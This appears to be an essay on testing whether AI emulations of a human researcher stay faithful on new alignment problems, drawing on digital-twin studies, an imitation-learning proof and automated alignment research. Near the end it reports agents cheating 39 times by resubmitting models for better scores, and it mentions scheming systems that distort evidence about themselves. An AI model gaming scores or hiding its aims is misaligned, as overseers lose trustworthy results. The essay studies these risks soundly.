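Mathematics has a way to recognise success, and recent results there are hard to reconcile with a strict limit on discovery. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mint reports in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every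 step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct.

Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported that AI had also helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind system had solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years.

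If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis lies outside the hull of Claude's training data, a language model can do what Kimuya and colleagues say it can't. If it lies inside, the hull contains the answer to one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and staying inside it is not much of a restriction. Claude did work with a mathematician and a proof language, so Kimuya and colleagues could reply that their limit applies to a language model working alone. But Brandt's emulation would have tools and human collaborators too.

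The proof is weaker evidence against Zahavy, who accepts that AI is becoming very good at deduction. The main question is whether the proof needed the kind of new idea he calls a jump. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes his remark and notes that mathematicians will spend months studying how the proof works. Until they understand it, nobody can say whether Claude invented something new in kind or combined an enormous number of familiar steps.

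Claude did not choose the direction entirely by itself either. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, by his own account, Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof is also no evidence about fidelity, since Claude was not trying to prove the hypothesis as any particular mathematician would have.

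### Why mathematics is an imperfect guide to alignment

The Riemann hypothesis was already a precise statement, so everyone knew what would count as a solution. John Sous, a Yale physicist, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. But in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, he says the messier work of building a model to explain something confusing is a different matter. In alignment, deciding what it would mean for a system to be safe is often a large part of the problem.

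Checking is also much harder outside mathematics. Sous and his colleagues re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked as wrong, and found a real physics error by the model in only 12. The rest had been marked wrong because of flawed questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading. If experts make this many mistakes with questions that have definite answers, they will probably find it even harder to grade a plan for overseeing a system that does not exist yet.

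A mathematically sound theory can still be wrong about the world. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) makes this point about physics, where a theory has to agree with future observations, often made over many years and by more than one group. Five days after Alpöge released his proof, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, developed with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that reactions ranged from praise to accusations of a publicity stunt. No program could settle that disagreement in a day, as the Lean checkers had done for the Riemann hypothesis.

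A proof about an AI system would cover only the system the mathematics describes, and the real one may differ in some way the proof leaves out. Alignment therefore needs observation, as physics does, but the decisive observation may come only when the system is deployed.

People can also accept a proof without understanding it or trusting its author. Several independent programs have checked Alpöge's proof, though no human yet fully understands it. They used an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. But if Brandt's emulation produced a plan for overseeing a more capable system, people would have to judge the reasoning themselves, and they would accept any mistake that seemed right to them.

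## What else could show fidelity on a problem the researcher never faced?

Even if a method of building emulations did well on historical episodes, its users would still want evidence about Paula Brandt's emulation and the problem it has been given. Before looking for it, they need to decide what would count as a correct answer.

### What Brandt would have done

A next-paper test scores predictions against a paper that exists. For a problem Brandt never worked on, the correct answer is what she would have done if she had. The testers have to fill in some details of that scenario, because she might do something quite different with a week and no colleagues than with five years and a research group.

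Even with the details fixed, there may be no single answer to what Brandt would do. If she could face the same problem twice with no memory of the first time, she might choose differently because of a conversation or something she had read. The emulation should therefore match the probability of each choice she might make. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) makes this precise by comparing the probability of each course of events when the imitator acts with its probability if the person had acted the whole time.

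Counting how often an emulation matches the researcher's choice can reward the less faithful emulation. Suppose Brandt would choose a detector 70 per cent of the time and confinement 30 per cent of the time. An emulation with exactly her probabilities would match her in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, of cases, but one that always proposed the detector would match her in 70 per cent. Testers can avoid this by asking for probabilities and scoring those, as they could for surprising papers.

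### Scoring against a person's own repeatability

Social scientists who simulate survey respondents have the same problem on a larger scale. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used what a participant had said to predict answers that the researchers had withheld.

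On 150 questions about politics, religion, family and similar subjects, the simulations were right 72.8 per cent of the time when they had both the interview and the survey answers. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5 per cent of the time, so the simulations' accuracy was 92 per cent of the participants' own consistency. But always choosing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time, which is already 75 per cent of that consistency. It is more informative to measure how far the simulations improved on the common answer. They covered 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, or about two-thirds.

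In the economic games, the interviews and surveys didn't help. Predictions based on them missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions based on demographic facts missed by 0.27, and guessing the average choice missed by 0.28. Participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Brandt's papers might similarly show how she likes to present her reasoning, but reveal much less about what she does when a deadline is close and an experiment has failed.

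The simulations were also too consistent. On questions with ordered answers, the participants' first and second responses correlated at 0.76, while the study's correction for unreliable answers implies a correlation well above 0.9 between two runs of the same simulation. An emulation of Brandt that never changed its answers between runs would be a poor likeness of her, even if each answer was plausible.

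Brandt's consistency would be harder to measure than a survey respondent's. People can answer a survey question twice without much effect on their opinions, but a researcher who spends a month on a hard problem learns from it, so her second attempt would build on the first. The testers could instead give her pairs of problems that differ only in surface details and see how often she approaches both in the same way, but they would have to assume that the two problems in each pair are equivalent for her.

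### Digital twins on new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset for building simulations of particular people, often called digital twins. It contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. When participants repeated 17 of the tasks, they matched their earlier answers with an average accuracy of 81.72 per cent. The twins' accuracy on these tasks was about 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the human figure.

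Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and whether they would share misinformation. The twins answered the same questions. An exact match scored 1, and a near miss scored slightly less. For example, if the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.83. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated how well differences between twins matched differences between people.

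| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference that chance could easily explain. They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that noise in people's own answers limits how well any twin can do, but that noise can't explain a figure this low. If people's repeated answers correlated at 0.64, a twin that exactly matched everyone's stable opinion would still reach 0.8.

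*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes two ways of correlating twins' answers with people's answers, across many people on one item and across many items for one person. The second correlation can be high even for a twin given no information about the person, because some statements get more agreement than others from nearly everybody. Likewise, an emulation could rank ten research plans much as Brandt does if most competent researchers would rank them that way. To show that it has captured something specific to her, it has to predict where she differs from them.

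Park and colleagues had more success with this. Their simulations based on demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent of the time. With interviews and surveys, they agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. So a model can learn to answer less like its default and more like a particular person. However, even after the researchers had removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, the interviews directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Brandt's papers may contain no such clues about a problem that is new in kind.

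### Giving both the same new problem

Testers can write a new problem and give it to both Brandt and the emulation, without waiting for her to publish. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues did something similar with the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, further on Dennett's works and asked both him and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four answers to each question from the model, without picking out the best, and asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

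The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his own answer 51 per cent of the time. Chance was 20 per cent, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and the 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

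This is impressive for such an old model, but the experiment measured whether people could tell the model's answers from Dennett's, which is an easier standard to meet than fidelity. Four answers to the same question could contradict one another and each still convince some of the experts. The questions were new, but Dennett had written about their themes. His own answers were also an imperfect standard, since he later wished he had added something to one of them.

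Brandt's testers could get more from the same design. Brandt would write her answer before seeing the emulation's, and judges would compare the decisions in the two answers, ignoring style. The testers could choose problems she would never have published on. They would have results within weeks, whereas sealed forecasts of her papers would take years. They could also hide these problems among ordinary requests.

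An afternoon's answer shows the researcher's first reaction to a problem, but not the work that takes her a long time. After three years on the problem, she might reject everything she wrote that day.

### Measuring fidelity at increasing distances

A set of new problems can also show how quickly fidelity falls as problems get less familiar. The digital-twin studies hint at such a decline: twins reached 88 per cent of people's own consistency on tasks from the original survey, but on entirely new studies they were no more accurate than a model given 14 demographic facts. These results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed. The first study also had no demographics-only baseline, so the twins' advantage may have been small even on the original tasks. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* also cautions that its test on Twin-2K data does not show whether twins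 would generalise to genuinely new constructs.

Brandt's testers could measure the decline properly by writing 50 problems and having independent researchers sort them into five levels of distance from her past work before anyone answers them. The nearest problems might include adapting a detector to a new model, and the furthest might include designing an institution for inspecting AI companies.

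The testers should plot how often the researcher repeats her own approach on the same chart, because she will probably be less predictable on unfamiliar problems. If she repeats her approach on 80 per cent of the nearest problems and 50 per cent of the furthest, an emulation whose score falls from 72 to 45 per cent may be losing very little fidelity. A fall to 25 per cent would be a real loss. With ten problems at each level, individual scores would be rough, since 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 40 and 89 per cent.

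If the emulation's score drops sharply between two levels, users know not to rely on it beyond that point. A steady score is harder to interpret, because it could still drop just past the last level tested. Distance in subject matter may also be the wrong thing to vary, since an alignment problem can look familiar and still be new in kind. The testers could instead vary what makes the problems hard. In one problem, an opposing team might read Brandt's plan and change its behaviour to defeat it. In another, she might have to commit to a decision with no second attempt. These problems would have some of the features that could make an alignment problem new, but the opposing team would still consist of people or AI systems that exist today.

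### Comparing how they reason

Biologists have a related problem when they use animals to predict what a substance will do to people. To know whether the animal is a good guide, they seem to need to know already how the substance affects people. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. His solution is to compare the mechanisms at the steps where the species are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds, readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, and much of the difference comes from how the liver processes it. Human livers process it more as rats' do, which is a reason to expect the rats' result in people. Researchers can compare how livers process the poison without giving anyone a harmful dose.

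Brandt's testers could look at where she and the emulation are most likely to differ, such as in which earlier case they compare a problem with, or what evidence makes them give up on an approach. They could record her thinking aloud on a new problem and compare this with the emulation's written reasoning. They could also change one feature of the problem and see how each responds. If both choose the same detector at first, but only Brandt abandons it when false alarms do twice as much harm, they had reached the same answer in different ways. Such comparisons can distinguish two emulations that give identical answers on an ordinary test.

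But the reasoning that a model or a person writes down may not be what produced the answer. Examining the network's internal states might show how the model reached its answer. Nobody can examine Brandt in the same detail, so this would not settle whether the two reason alike, but it could show whether the emulation treats test questions differently from other requests.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this general approach process-focused evaluation. It examines the system that produced a piece of research, whereas output-focused evaluation examines the research itself. The aim is to learn how the system's behaviour on tasks that people can evaluate well carries over to tasks that they can't. Carlsmith thinks behavioural experiments can be extremely powerful here, even if people understand little of what happens inside the system. He makes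 an exception for systems that scheme, meaning they seek power and deliberately distort the evidence about themselves.

Steel's method works for aflatoxin because biologists know which steps matter. In a new kind of problem, the decisive step might be one Brandt has never had to take, and then her past reasoning would contain nothing to compare with the emulation's version of that step.

### An imitator that asks for help

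All of these tests take place before anyone relies on the emulation. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps checking with the person while it works. It starts with many hypotheses about how the person makes decisions and updates their probabilities each time it observes one of her decisions. At every step it considers the most probable hypotheses. A hypothesis is included if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable hypotheses, where α is a small number that the developers choose.

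For each possible action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. Suppose one hypothesis about Brandt gives 70 per cent to a detector, 20 to confinement and 10 to a shutdown rule, and the other gives them 60, 10 and 30. The lowest figures are 60, 10 and 10, which total 80, so the imitator acts on its own 80 per cent of the time and asks Brandt to decide the other 20 per cent. If one hypothesis instead gave 90, 5 and 5, and the other gave 5, 90 and 5, the lowest figures would total only 15 per cent, and the imitator would ask her 85 per cent of the time.

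This directly addresses the problem of hypotheses that agree on every past case but differ on new ones. The imitator doesn't have to identify the right one, because it asks when they disagree.

Cohen and colleagues prove that such an imitator will ask less and less often and that, with high probability, its choices will converge on the person's. They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. Unlike earlier guarantees, theirs doesn't assume that the imitator can practise by restarting a task, so it suits decisions that nobody can repeat.

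The guarantees hold only if the true description of Brandt is among the hypotheses from the beginning. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings, because no computer model of a person will be exactly right. If every hypothesis makes the same wrong prediction about a new problem, the imitator will confidently do something that Brandt would not. The result about unlikely events also requires the world to respond to a decision in the same way whoever makes it.

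The formal limit on the number of questions is also very high. Suppose the true description starts with a probability of 1 per cent, α is 0.0001, and there are three possible actions. The true description then has at least a 99 per cent chance of staying among the leading hypotheses, but the imitator could ask about each of its first 7 × 10¹⁵ decisions without exceeding the limit.

In practice the imitator may ask for help far less often. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients, and the imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about her choices. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. But the hypotheses included the true description of her choices, and the same three clients kept coming back.

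At a similar rate, 1,000 copies of Brandt's emulation working on projects of 50 decisions each would ask her about 2,000 questions. At half an hour each, answering them would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The hypotheses would disagree more on unfamiliar problems, so the copies would ask more questions. If they asked about half of their decisions, answering would take her more than six years. Her answers would ensure fidelity on those decisions, but only because she would be making them herself.

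### Testing the work instead of the likeness

Another response is that fidelity is the wrong aim. People want alignment problems solved, and if they can test a solution directly, it doesn't matter whose work it resembles. The best evidence for this view comes from the Anthropic project whose agents outperformed human researchers at reducing deception. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes the comparison in detail.

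Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents had no access to the test examples and never learned of a further benchmark that the researchers used to check whether the methods generalised.

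For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved safety and passed a check that the model's general abilities were intact.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted ideas without seeing the results, while the agents could improve theirs over many rounds. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts on each failure, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose what to measure and refine the methods that agents find.

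They also compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This is mildly discouraging for emulation, because an emulation would mainly produce ideas like a human researcher's, and actual human ideas didn't help the agents on these tasks. But all of the agents had read the same human literature first, and a single written idea contains much less of a researcher's judgement than she would bring to the whole project.

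The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became the reported method for a failure. The researchers could catch the cheating partly because they had an objective score to check against.

Chen and colleagues limit their claims to measurable failures, which excludes tasks such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors or getting a model to reveal what it knows. They also note that some failures have no benchmark because they first appear in the most advanced models, so the agents have nothing to improve against. Those failures include many of the unprecedented problems people would want an emulation for.

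### When resemblance may be the only evidence

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automating hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if the agents doing the work weren't trying to deceive anyone. These tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One is deciding what to measure, since researchers can't safely test an advanced system by letting it loose where it could do serious harm. Another is deciding which research directions deserve resources.

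Carlsmith similarly distinguishes three kinds of work. In "number-go-up" work, people only have to check whether a score improved. In normal science, they can test hypotheses against experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker. A commenter on a forum copy of *can we safely automate alignment research* objects that normal science depends on conceptual progress more than he allows. That is probably true, but concepts in an experimental science eventually have to produce predictions that work.

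For conceptual work, supporters of emulation can argue that resemblance to a trusted person may be all the evidence anyone has. If developers train an agent to produce arguments that reviewers approve of, they also reward it for mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Training an emulation only to match Brandt does not reward it for winning their approval. It will still make mistakes, but if it is faithful, they will be ones Brandt would make, and her colleagues have had years to learn what those are.

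This is a good reason to prefer a faithful emulation to an agent trained for approval, but it holds only if there are grounds to trust Brandt's conceptual judgement. Her colleagues know how good she is at building detectors because they could see whether her detectors worked. They have less evidence about whether she is right on questions nobody has settled. Her reputation on those questions may rest on the same flawed human judgement that makes the agents' work hard to assess.

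Carlsmith's standard for automated alignment research is that it should be at least as good as the work of top human experts, which is a standard of competence, not fidelity. He hopes to reach it in stages. Automated researchers would first do large amounts of empirical work that people can check, including experiments on how to evaluate research and how AI systems generalise. People would then use the results to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant errors in arguments and see which review methods catch them. This could reduce the need to rely on an emulation's likeness to Brandt, though planted errors may be easier to find than errors nobody has thought of.

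Running more copies of Brandt would not make up for weak evaluation. If she would overlook a flaw in a plan, 1,000 faithful emulations of her would probably overlook it too, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Users could build emulations of researchers who disagree with her and have them criticise the plan. But if all the emulations run on the same language model, they may share that model's blind spots.
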